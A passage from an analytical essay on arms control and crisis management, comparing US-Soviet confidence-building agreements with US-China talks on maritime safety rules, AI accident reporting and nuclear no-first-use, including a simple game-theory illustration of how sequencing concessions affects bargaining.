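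Naval staffs settled the text of the U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea treaty in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to the practical nature of the talks and the lack of political attention.

American officials believed the agreement worked. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become much rarer since the agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop in the first ten years. Neither gives annual counts, and both come from people with reason to be proud of the agreement. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, add that incidents fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before there were any talks, and rose again in 1970, so the numbers could evidently change a good deal without an agreement.

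The yearly reviews are better evidence, because the participants described what they changed. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

The reviews also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules near an American landing ship in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The delegation went but declined the usual lavish entertainment. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea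 Celebrations*, reports that the Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

### Moscow's principles

The Soviet Union wanted agreement on principles as well as on notices and signals. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, four days after the sea agreement, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations. They agreed to base relations on peaceful coexistence, a phrase Chinese officials also use, and recognised that seeking unilateral advantage at the other's expense was inconsistent with this. Soviet leaders valued the document as American recognition that the two powers were equals.

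In his memoirs, Kissinger treated the 1972 principles as a standard for judging Soviet behaviour, though not as a contract that anyone could enforce. Pye attributed a similar use of principles to Chinese negotiators, along with accusations that the other side had broken them. American critics of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the 1970s, later made the same accusation, arguing that Moscow had broken the 1972 principles by backing one side in Angola's civil war.

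Kissinger had a lower opinion of the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973. Brezhnev had first proposed that the two powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. This would have alarmed America's NATO allies, because the alliance's defence plans relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons if a Soviet invasion could not be stopped otherwise. After more than a year of talks, Kissinger wrote, the proposal had become a rather banal statement that both sides wanted peace. It did commit them to urgent consultations if a nuclear war seemed possible. He considered the text marginally useful and doubted it had been worth the effort.

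Four months after the signing, during the Arab–Israeli war, Brezhnev warned that Soviet forces might intervene alone, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. The agreement prevented neither the warning nor the alert. The two governments did use the hotline during that war, which seems to support the American view of what is worth negotiating.

By the late 1980s, however, the practical agreements also stated principles. The preambles to the 1987 and 1988 agreements both affirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev had jointly endorsed in Geneva in 1985. So two of the most technical agreements in the series followed a shared statement of principle, although their procedures did not depend on it.

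### Principles and measures in one text

In Europe, one document included both approaches. Moscow had wanted a conference on European security since the 1950s. According to SHR Monitor's *The Helsinki Final Act* (2026), Moscow's allies promoted the idea as a way to preserve the status quo in Europe, and NATO governments opposed it for the same reason. When preparations began in 1972, NATO members decided to add some practical measures to the agenda.

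The *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe*, which 35 countries signed in Helsinki in 1975, contains a declaration of ten principles, including respect for sovereignty and existing frontiers, followed under the same heading by a document on confidence-building measures. The main practical measure was 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops.

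The practical measures were partly a European idea. In a paper now in the Ford Library, US officials called them "modest but significant" and noted that the smaller European countries had pressed for them. The measures also served political aims. The declassified *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) by NATO officials describes the conference's security agenda as otherwise "purely political and declaratory". The allies wanted to give the agenda concrete content, but they also wanted to answer Soviet propaganda, and their military aims came second.

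Agreeing on one text did little to bring the two sides' ways of working closer. The NATO study compares the discussion at the follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977–78 to two conferences in the same room. Western delegates went through the measures one by one, while East European delegates talked about détente, disarmament and a Soviet "platform of action."

Yet the Warsaw Pact countries kept their specific promise to give notice of major manoeuvres. By early 1979 they had done so for all nine of theirs, and NATO countries for all thirteen of theirs. According to the NATO study, the Eastern notices gave little information, and observers often saw staged demonstrations for only a few hours. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, reports that governments gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres from 1975 to 1986 and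 let foreign observers attend 47 of them, under narrow restrictions.

In Stockholm in 1986, the same countries replaced much of this with stricter rules:

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Yearly calendar of exercises | None | Due by 15 November for the next year |
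| Very large exercises | No limit | None above 75,000 troops unless announced in the calendar year before last |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, beginning within 36 hours of a request |

The inspections mattered most because a country that doubted a notice could now send people to check, whereas under the Helsinki rules it could only complain.

### Causes or results of better relations

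The talks on new measures were stalled for most of the eleven years between Helsinki and Stockholm, and they moved forward when Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The step from Helsinki to Stockholm therefore fits Kennedy's hope for gradual progress less well than it appears to. Launch notices followed a similar course, with a proposal in 1982 and an agreement in 1988.

Richter concludes that governments could carry out and strengthen the early European measures only once they had a general understanding about détente, which supports the objection that the measures mainly resulted from better relations. Redden and Saunders find three reasons Moscow accepted rules at sea: both sides had come to fear that an incident could grow into a war, each now spied on the other in much the same way, and political relations were improving. They think the fear of escalation probably mattered most. A Soviet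 interpreter told the Americans privately that Soviet naval leaders worried about the seamanship of their own young captains.

The objection applies less well to the hotline, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963, when the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles and détente had barely begun. They needed a severe fright to reach that agreement, but they did not need equal forces or friendly relations. A communications link may depend less on those conditions than rules that restrain a navy or notices that reveal military activity.

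Several measures also outlasted the conditions that produced them. Alberque and colleagues report that Russia says it kept sending launch notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Russia even warned the United States before firing a new ballistic missile at Ukraine in 2024. New START expired in February 2026, and neither side has accused the other of ending the notices.

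So good relations seem to matter more for making these agreements than for keeping them. But their survival is only limited evidence, since a government gives up very little by announcing a missile test. More ambitious practical measures failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data on missile launches around the clock. It never opened, because the two governments could not settle disputes over missile defence, funding, tax and legal liability. Considering only the hotline and the sea agreement would therefore overstate how often the step-by-step approach works.

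Another, more modest argument for step-by-step work is that negotiators who draft procedures during bad years have something ready when their leaders want an agreement. In May 1988, this preparation allowed the two sides to finish in two days. The early drafting saved time once relations had improved, although it had not caused the improvement.

### Why the template is hard to transfer to China

Susan Thornton, the retired American diplomat who co-wrote the account of the Bali dispute, argues in an essay for the Stimson Center that the Soviet agreements are a poor guide to dealing with Beijing. She writes that Washington and Moscow reached them when relations were improving, their forces were roughly equal, and both wanted to spend less on weapons. When she wrote, relations between Washington and Beijing were deteriorating, China's nuclear arsenal was much smaller than America's, and neither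 side was eager to cut spending.

The location of the encounters may matter even more. American and Soviet ships met all over the world, and each side spied near the other's coast, so both gained from rules that made spying safer. But most of the dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces happen close to China. Chinese officials regard the American surveillance flights and voyages there as hostile and want them to stop. A safety rule would make those operations easier to continue, so it would favour the United States on the point in dispute.

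Redden and Saunders found that the existing rules at sea were adequate. They thought Chinese crews sometimes ignored the rules to discourage American surveillance by making it riskier. One Chinese officer told Americans that his country's military valued the safety of its crews but put national security first. Schelling's theory depends on both sides wanting to reduce the risk of an accident, so it is much less helpful if one side finds some of that risk useful.

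Openness about military activity raises a similar problem. Thornton argues that China relies on uncertainty about its capabilities and intentions to restrain the United States, especially over Taiwan. A stronger opponent that is reassured by notices of military activity may also learn from them how far it can safely go. China agreed to exchange such notices with Russia in 2009, but it has resisted a formal agreement with the United States, citing the risk of revealing too much to American intelligence.

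The two sides also disagree about the order of work. Redden and Saunders describe a Chinese top-down approach, which requires a good political relationship before the two sides deal with sensitive military issues. They say the American preference for working from the bottom up comes from the Cold War. In the regular maritime safety talks that the two militaries set up in 1998, for example, American officers have wanted to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while Chinese officers have used the meetings to raise broader political and military questions.

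Some Americans did not want to apply the Soviet model to China either. The article *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement: A Recipe for Disaster* argues against such an agreement, mainly because it would give China's navy the status that the Soviet navy had enjoyed and because the two countries interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways. The argument about status is weaker now that China's navy operates much farther from home. In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought that such growth might give Beijing more reason to accept restraint within 10 to 15 years. Most of that time has passed, and Alberque and colleagues report a sharp rise over the past decade in incidents that Chinese ships and aircraft started.

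An emergency line for AI accidents would avoid some of these difficulties. Either government could need a warning, and the line would not help one patrol the other's coast. In this respect it resembles the 1963 hotline more than the sea agreement. But a government might hesitate to send a useful accident report because it might reveal what a company's most advanced model can do. The 1963 memorandum avoided this problem because it did not require either side to report anything.

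## Why the order of business matters to each side

Even without any negotiating traditions, two delegations could disagree over the order of business, because either side may lose interest in the rest once it gets what it wants. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China, while Chinese forces operate near the United States much less often. The American military was also far stronger for most of the past 30 years. These facts alone give Beijing a reason to want principles first and Washington a reason to want practical measures first.

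### What a principle can restrain

A specific rule restrains only the conduct it describes. If two air forces agree to keep their aircraft a certain distance apart, the rule affects how a pilot flies near the other country, but not whether the flight takes place. A promise to respect each other's security concerns is vaguer, but a Chinese diplomat could cite it against the flight itself, an arms sale to Taiwan or a new base nearby. The United States has more forces abroad than China, so such a promise restrains more of its conduct. The tactical reasons Pye gave for opening with principles would therefore appeal to any weaker party.

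Washington could sign the promise and continue the flights. Beijing could then cite the text to other governments but would have no way to stop the flights.

Chinese statements fit this reasoning. An editorial in China Daily (2021) called trust and mutual respect the foundation for any guardrails. Zhao (2023), in *US actions pushing 'guardrails' off track*, reports that two senior diplomats at the Chinese embassy in Washington later argued that the priority should be "guidelines" for safe traffic instead of guardrails. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, write that Beijing sees the American interest in crisis hotlines as a distraction from what it considers the root problem, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and "core interests".

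A weaker country that expects to grow stronger also has a reason to put off detailed rules. Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under Biden, writes in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that Beijing has long feared that agreements with Washington would make its military inferiority permanent.

### The unequal cost of openness

Suppose one country has 1,000 missile launchers, another has 50, and each could destroy any of the other's launchers it found. If both reveal where 40 of their launchers are, the first still has 960 hidden and the second has 10. The same disclosure puts only the second country's ability to retaliate in doubt.

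Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars on why China is less open than the United States. Hu Bo of Peking University contends that China cannot be as open while the two countries are militarily unequal, whereas Washington and Moscow were military equals. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others, and that it keeps a high level of secrecy. In an Asia Times article drawing on years of unofficial talks, David Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, expected Chinese officials to worry about both American firepower and the American ability to find and neutralise Chinese forces.

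Openness can help the stronger side. Campbell observes that Washington usually advertises its military strength, hoping to deter adversaries, whereas Beijing prefers to keep American forces uncertain. In her Stimson Center essay, Thornton notes that the Cold War talks assumed both sides could become more open in a balanced way, which proved difficult even between equals.

If weakness were the whole explanation, Chinese secrecy should have eased as Chinese forces grew, but Campbell thinks it increased. He thinks the Communist Party sees confidence-building measures as a threat to its control over decisions in a crisis, although some Chinese officers and analysts would like more openness. Campbell is not a neutral source, since he spent years seeking these arrangements for Washington. But party control would explain why secrecy has persisted even though much of the military gap has closed.

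### Seat belts for a speeding driver

Freeman and McFarland's title likens hotlines and codes of conduct to safety features that may lead a driver to go faster. On this view, they embolden American forces and lend legitimacy to the operations Beijing wants to stop. The title is the two American scholars' own summary of what experts believe Chinese leaders think. The nearest official statement came in March 2023 from Qin Gang, then foreign minister, who was talking about the whole relationship rather than ships and aircraft. He said that if the United States did not brake and kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing".

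Chinese officials and analysts have also applied the objection to military encounters. In 2021 Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it kept adding forces in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). "Don't come, and then it will be safe," a Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. Santoro heard the related complaint that Washington creates crises near China and then demands that Beijing help manage them.

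American officials reply that the flights and voyages are lawful and that the danger comes from reckless Chinese interceptions. They can also answer that the objection holds only if American commanders would operate less when operations are more dangerous. Crisis Group cites a Beijing think tank's count of nearly 1,000 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2020 and 1,200 in 2021, although a planned safety meeting had collapsed in December 2020. Two years of figures are weak evidence, but they show no sign that the danger deterred commanders.

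Still, a government may believe that danger deters even if it does not. Redden and Saunders see the deliberately risky Chinese interceptions as an example of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". A safety rule would remove that threat. Not all Chinese experts accept this view. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* describes a 2021 article in which the scholar Zhang Tuosheng recommended more channels, rules and confidence-building measures, much as Washington does.

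### The 1998 agreement

In October 1994, Chinese and American forces confronted each other in the Yellow Sea, near the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The two militaries then began to discuss safety at sea, and in January 1998 their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provides for regular meetings between officers, which have taken place in most years since. Unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, it contains no detailed rules for ships and aircraft. In *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, Doshi (2020) considers it substantially weaker than the US–Soviet agreement it was modelled on.

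The two governments had agreed to meet without agreeing on the purpose of the meetings. In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing there. The crew came home after the US government sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. Neither side insisted on settling who had caused the collision.

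The two sides have argued ever since over whether to discuss safety procedures or wider policy. In 2005 they created a separate dialogue for policy questions, but the argument continued. At a special meeting in August 2009, after Chinese vessels had confronted the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, the Americans complained of dangerous interceptions, and the Chinese replied that American surveillance was the root cause.

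Zhang Wei, a researcher at a Nanjing University centre, gives a Chinese account of that meeting in *The “Freedom of Navigation” Debate Between China and the US* (2018). Zhang argues that the Americans talked about "safety of navigation" because they were reluctant to face the real issue, national security. An American officer could likewise argue that Chinese officers talk about national security to avoid discussing how their pilots fly.

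In December 2020 the United States and China did not hold a planned meeting because they could not agree on an agenda. The head of American forces in the region said China did not honour its agreements. A Chinese analyst told Crisis Group that the Americans had refused every Chinese request beforehand. The two sides met a year later, and the Chinese defence ministry said afterwards that the safety of ships and aircraft was "indivisible from national security".

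### The 2014 memoranda

The two governments agreed on two more texts in 2014, neither of them binding. One covers notifying each other of major military activities. The other, the Rules of Behaviour for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, is closer to the kind of detail Washington had wanted in 1998. It encourages crews to communicate, keep a safe distance, and avoid reckless manoeuvres and simulated attacks. The two militaries use the meetings set up in 1998 to review how they have applied these rules.

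The text sets no fixed safe distance, so crews are to consider visibility, traffic and hazards. A close pass that is safe for an experienced pilot may be dangerous for a new one. Under an annex on encounters between aircraft, added in 2015, pilots are to follow civil aviation procedures only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements".

The rules also have a gap where the two sides are most likely to clash. Experts from both countries told Crisis Group that the rules do not cover territorial seas, the waters up to 12 nautical miles from a country's coast. But the governments disagree about which parts of the South China Sea are territorial seas, and therefore about where the rules apply. In September 2018 a Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer less than 12 nautical miles from Gaven Reef, which China has built up.

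Both governments have accused each other of violating the memorandum. Seapower reported that when a Chinese destroyer pointed a laser at an American patrol aircraft west of Guam, the US Pacific Fleet called this inconsistent with the memorandum. In October 2023 the Chinese military released video of the American destroyer *Ralph Johnson* passing about 670 metres in front of a Chinese ship. According to The Washington Times (2023), the Chinese side said the manoeuvre broke the same rules. A loosely worded practical measure can evidently be used to make accusations, just as a principle can.

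The record on safety is better than these exchanges suggest. American and Chinese forces have had no collision since 2001. Hu (2022), in *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S*, puts encounters at more than ten a day and considers most of them safe and professional. The Pacific Fleet reported 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters between 2016 and late 2018. If Hu's figure is roughly right for those years too, that is well under one per cent of the total. But one bad encounter can cause a crisis, and in October 2023 a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American bomber at night.

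It is hard to tell how much of this the agreements explain. Some experts credit them with making encounters more professional, while others credit long practice. Zhang calls the newer rules "critical" for preventing escalation and views them more favourably than Doshi does. The latest meeting, in Hawaii in May 2026, covered both practical matters and principles. China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026) reports that the officers assessed how well each side had followed the rules, and that the Chinese military restated its opposition to close reconnaissance.

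China's position has also moved with its interests. Beijing long argued that foreign militaries needed permission to operate in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast. According to Crisis Group, Chinese experts have relied less on this legal argument and more on security arguments as the Chinese navy has become more active in other countries' zones. A cultural explanation would not predict this shift.

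### A worked illustration

Washington wants a practical measure, such as a rule for reporting AI accidents, and Beijing wants a principle, such as a promise not to use the reports as grounds for sanctions. Suppose each side gains 3 points by getting what it wants and loses 1 by granting what the other wants. They can also settle for a vague statement.

| Outcome | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
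| Vague statement | +1 | +1 |
| Measure alone | +3 | −1 |
| Principle alone | −1 | +3 |
| Measure and principle together | +2 | +2 |

Both sides prefer the full exchange to the statement, but one of them has to go first. Suppose Beijing accepts the measure, and let q be the probability that Washington then accepts the principle. Beijing gets 2 if Washington follows and −1 if it does not, so its expected payoff is 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1. This is more than the 1 it would get from the statement only if q is above two-thirds. If Beijing puts q at 60 per cent, its expected payoff is 0.8 and it is better off with the statement. The same calculation applies to Washington if it moves first.

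Beijing also has good reason to doubt that Washington will follow. Once Washington has the measure, it has gained 3, and accepting the principle would reduce this to 2. In a single exchange, a government that cared only about its own score would therefore not accept the principle. Both sides can foresee this, so they choose the statement, although both would prefer the full exchange. Signing the two texts on the same day does not solve the problem if one takes effect at once and the other is a promise to behave a certain way for years.

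Splitting the exchange into ten paired steps reduces the danger. In the first step, China might report one kind of accident, and the United States might promise not to impose sanctions over reports of that kind. Each step is a tenth of the whole exchange, so the side that moves first risks 0.1 at a time instead of 1 and can stop if the other does not follow. The second side can still save 0.1 by stopping at the first step, but it would give up the remaining nine steps, worth 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total.

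The side that moves first then needs less confidence in the other. If it thinks its counterpart will either complete all ten steps or stop at the first, it should prefer the exchange when it puts the chance of completion above about 52 per cent. This is true even if a failed exchange also rules out the vague statement.

When two sides trade concessions in ten small steps, the last step remains a problem, because the side that moves second then has nothing further to lose by stopping. If the first side expects this, it will refuse to take the tenth step. The ninth then becomes the last, and in theory the whole exchange can unravel this way. Small steps therefore work best when neither side knows which will be the last, or when stopping early would damage a government's reputation in other talks.

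### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

When governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating on an agreement becomes less attractive, but reaching one can become harder. The American political scientist James Fearon made this argument in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Governments have to agree on the terms of a deal before they can enforce it, and if they expect the deal to last, each has more reason to hold out for better terms.

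Suppose a deal is worth 2 a year to one side, and different wording would add 0.5 a year. Holding out for that wording means losing a year's benefit, or 2. If the deal will last three years, the better wording is worth 1.5 in total, so it makes sense to sign now. If it will last 20 years, the wording is worth 10, and waiting can be worthwhile even with only a one in four chance that the other side will give way.

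Wording matters especially in statements of principle, because governments may quote them for decades, as they still do with the Taiwan communiqués of 1972 and 1982. Negotiators who expect a sentence to be cited for 50 years have good reason to fight over it. They can agree much faster on a text that neither side expects to be held to, which may help explain the loose wording of 2014.

### What the model leaves out

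In the illustration, both sides can see whether the other has followed. In practice they may disagree about this, as the scholars and former officials did over Bali. Washington might believe it had shown respect while Beijing believed Washington had broken its promise, and each would then see the other as the one that stopped.

In the model, accepting a measure also means using it. Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing has often negotiated new military channels after a crisis to repair relations, then left them unused in the next crisis. If so, Beijing may lose much less than 1 by signing, and Washington may gain much less than 3 from the measure.

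Two governments can start by reporting one kind of accident and add others later, but a promise of equal treatment is hard to divide into steps. The side that wants that principle may therefore have to wait until the end for most of what it wants, which would give it a reason to reject small steps altogether.

Finally, other countries' ships are also involved. Five days before the Hawaii meeting opened, a Canadian frigate passed through the Taiwan Strait, and the day before it opened, China's military drove a Dutch frigate away from the Paracel Islands. China Daily held Washington responsible for restraining its allies. A US promise about its own ships would not have covered either voyage, and Washington may be unable to make a promise that does.

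## No-first-use against risk reduction in nuclear talks

For about 30 years, Chinese officials in nuclear talks have asked the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials have asked for what they call risk reduction, which includes notices of missile launches, crisis channels and more information about Chinese forces. As with ships near China's coast, America's allies complicate the bargaining, because several of them rely on Washington's threat to use nuclear weapons first.

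### A draft treaty and two promises

China announced its no-first-use pledge on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, and its leaders have repeated it unchanged ever since. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, calls the pledge the most restrictive declared policy of any nuclear-armed country.

In January 1994 Beijing tried to turn the pledge into a treaty. It sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft under which the five countries would commit never to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The other four did not take it up.

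Russia was willing to promise no first use to China alone. In September 1994, Presidents Jiang Zemin and Boris Yeltsin declared that neither country would use nuclear weapons first against the other or aim strategic missiles at it. Less than a year earlier, Russia had dropped the Soviet Union's general no-first-use pledge. It therefore gave up first use against China, on paper, but kept the option against NATO. Russia and China repeated the promise in a 2001 treaty, and in 2009 they agreed to notify each other of launches.

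This is the order that people expect of China, since the country that gave the promise later got the practical measure. But the measure came 15 years after the promise. By 2009 Russia and China had also settled their border and become much friendlier, which may explain the notices better than the promise does.

In June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that neither country would aim its strategic nuclear weapons at the other. Chinese officials had wanted a no-first-use pledge as well, but they dropped that condition and Washington accepted the narrower promise. De-targeting constrained both sides very little, because crews can enter new targets within minutes and neither government could check the other's missiles. American officials agreed to an unverifiable promise when they found its terms acceptable, so the lack of verification cannot be their only objection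 to no-first-use.

### One meeting in Washington

In November 2023, senior American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington. In its readout, the United States called for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical measures to reduce risks, including in space. American officials later said they had proposed specific measures, among them advance notice of missile launches. China, in its readout, described a broad exchange on arms control and non-proliferation.

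The two sides did not meet again. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had put off a new round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives the same reason, but it may not be the whole explanation. Mount notes that reports that China had declined a second meeting were already circulating in May. American officials also complained that Beijing had never given a substantive answer to their proposals.

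Much the same thing had happened in 2008. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, recalls the episode in *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection of Chinese and American essays on nuclear dialogue. After repeated American requests, the two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon that April and agreed to hold another. Later that year the United States approved an arms sale to Taiwan, China suspended military exchanges, and the second seminar never took place.

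In both cases the two sides held one official meeting and then stopped, and Beijing's stated reason was Taiwan. Because Beijing linked the talks to Taiwan, a different agenda would not have kept them going. Even if the delegations had spent the whole 2023 meeting on no-first-use, an arms sale to Taiwan could still have stopped the next round.

Within days of announcing the suspension, China submitted a paper on no-first-use to a conference in Geneva preparing for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The paper called on the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to negotiate a mutual no-first-use treaty or issue a joint political statement. An American official could reasonably see this as a way to look constructive while avoiding the practical proposals from November. A Chinese official could answer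 that Beijing had been making the same request since 1994 and had yet to receive a serious reply.

Two months later, on 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It told the United States beforehand, a step it had earlier declined to discuss. The Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction. Japan's government said it had received no notice of a missile test. China was evidently willing to warn Washington about a launch when it chose to, without accepting a duty to do so every time. One notice, given to some countries and not others, is not a confidence-building system, but it suggests that Beijing may object more to being obliged to give notice than to sharing the information.

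### Why China starts with the pledge

Chinese experts regard no-first-use as a way to change what nuclear weapons are for. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University who once ran the arms control division of a Chinese research institute, argues in Roberts's collection that countries will want large arsenals as long as they think of nuclear weapons as usable or as a source of world leadership. In his view, governments must reduce the role of the weapons before disarmament is possible. This is a practical reason to discuss no-first-use before limits on numbers, because such limits will not last if both sides still plan to use the weapons early in a war.

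The pledge also addresses what Chinese planners fear most, an American strike that destroys most of their missiles before they can respond. According to Yao, the pledge has long guided the size and deployment of China's forces. For decades China stored its warheads at central sites, away from the missiles, so crews would have had to collect and fit them in a crisis. Mount points out that this made the force slower and easier to destroy, and that accepting these weaknesses was a way for China to show it meant what it promised.

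No-first-use is much more specific than "mutual respect". It forbids a particular act, and a government that took it seriously would have to change its war plans. In that respect it is more like the formulas Zartman and Berman described than like a preamble.

The pledge would serve Chinese interests in other ways. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, suspect that Beijing mainly wants to stop Washington from using nuclear weapons against a conventional Chinese attack, for example on Taiwan, and to weaken American alliances. Both men took part in many unofficial talks with Chinese experts, and Robert Gromoll had been a State Department official. Their suspicion is plausible, but it doesn't exclude the other reasons, since a government can believe that a rule is good for everyone and also see that it would help its own army.

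### What Americans doubt

In February 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded America's nuclear forces, told a Senate committee, "I could drive a truck through that no first use policy." The remark, which Mount quotes, reflects a common view in Washington that China's promise has too many possible exceptions.

Some of the doubts come from Chinese experts. In the unofficial talks, according to Santoro and Gromoll, some Chinese participants thought China could not keep the pledge if the United States were destroying its nuclear forces with accurate conventional weapons. Others asked whether the pledge covered Taiwan, since it concerns other countries and Beijing considers the island part of China. The Chinese side also disclosed that Beijing had debated whether to keep the policy and had decided to keep it. An American planner may remember mainly that the leadership considered dropping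 the pledge, while a Chinese diplomat may remember mainly that it decided not to.

China's build-up since 2020 has added to the doubts. The Pentagon believes that China keeps part of its force at higher readiness than before, will probably prepare many of its new silo and submarine missiles to launch on warning of an attack, and probably wants lower-yield warheads for regional wars. In 2018 the retired Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang argued that China could not abandon no-first-use without greatly expanding its arsenal. The arsenal has since expanded greatly, so Americans can use his argument to question China's commitment to the policy.

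That doesn't prove the policy has changed. China may want more missiles so that enough of them survive a first strike. A country that launches on a warning of incoming nuclear missiles also believes it is firing second, although it will have fired first if the warning is false. Mount accepts that China could do all of this and keep its pledge, but he thinks the expansion marks a fundamental change in the thinking behind the arsenal.

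Washington's other main objection concerns its allies. The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and it has never ruled out using them first. The Obama administration considered a no-first-use policy in 2010 and again near its end. In early 2017 Biden, then vice president, said it was hard to imagine a plausible case in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first. But when his own administration consulted allies, they strongly opposed a pledge. Santoro and Gromoll add that a pledge might lead some allies to build their own nuclear weapons, which Beijing would like even less than the current US policy.

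They also find a contradiction in the Chinese position. Beijing would have less need to worry about its ability to retaliate if it believed an American no-first-use pledge, and little reason to ask for one if it didn't. But rivals neither fully trust nor fully dismiss most of each other's promises. A government may think that a pledge makes an attack less likely, perhaps because officers plan and train differently under it, and still want missiles in case it is wrong.

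### Mount's reply

Adam Mount, of the Federation of American Scientists, is also sceptical of declarations. He doubts that a no-first-use statement by either country would have much effect in a crisis over Taiwan, because military planners on both sides would keep preparing for the other to break it. He argues that governments can give no-first-use substance through their military plans and forces, whether or not they announce it.

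An American president could, for example, tell the Pentagon to develop more non-nuclear options for the most likely wars. The president could also order that the arsenal's size and readiness not depend on plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces first, or rule out limited nuclear strikes as a way to make up for weak conventional forces in a region. The aim is to keep any president from having to choose between using nuclear weapons and surrendering. Mount thinks such changes would meet less resistance from Congress and allies than a public pledge, partly because they are less visible.

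This is also the weak point of his proposal as a way to improve relations with China. Presidential guidance cannot reassure Beijing if Beijing never sees it. China's old practice of storing warheads separately was a more useful signal because foreign intelligence services could learn something about it. An internal American policy might make nuclear war less likely without easing the dispute between the two governments.

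Mount also suggests holding talks about no-first-use without trying to agree on a pledge. Chinese officials could ask why Washington insists on keeping the option of using nuclear weapons first, and when it might do so in Korea. American officials could ask how China's promise applies to cases such as a conventional strike on the Chinese mainland, an attack on nuclear command systems, or an attack on a base that holds both nuclear and conventional missiles. The talks would put Beijing's principle on the agenda while giving Washington specific answers about Chinese plans.

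The difficulty is that the two sides would expect different results from the talks. Mount writes that American officials would have to make clear that the talks would not lead to a no-first-use pledge. Chinese officials might then wonder why they should explain their war plans when the Americans had ruled out the one thing they wanted.

### Fifteen years of Track 1.5 talks

The two sides have had almost no official contact on nuclear weapons, so most of the evidence about how they discuss them comes from a series of Track 1.5 meetings. From 2004 to 2019, experts, retired officers and serving officials acting in a private capacity met 22 times, roughly half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid about $5 million for the meetings, or roughly $230,000 each. Two Chinese institutes with links to the military and the foreign ministry were the main partners.

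The United States wanted what Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called "demystification", with each side explaining its nuclear policy to the other. It also hoped the meetings would lead to official talks. The participants became steadily more senior, and according to Yao, the Beijing dialogue grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80. Officers from China's missile force began attending in 2009, first as observers in the back row and later as speakers.

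The organisers began with prepared papers, and for the first few years the participants mostly recited national positions. They also found they were using the same words differently. Chinese experts objected to "deterrence", the most basic term in American nuclear policy, because it suggested blackmail to them. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese participants looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening deterrence.

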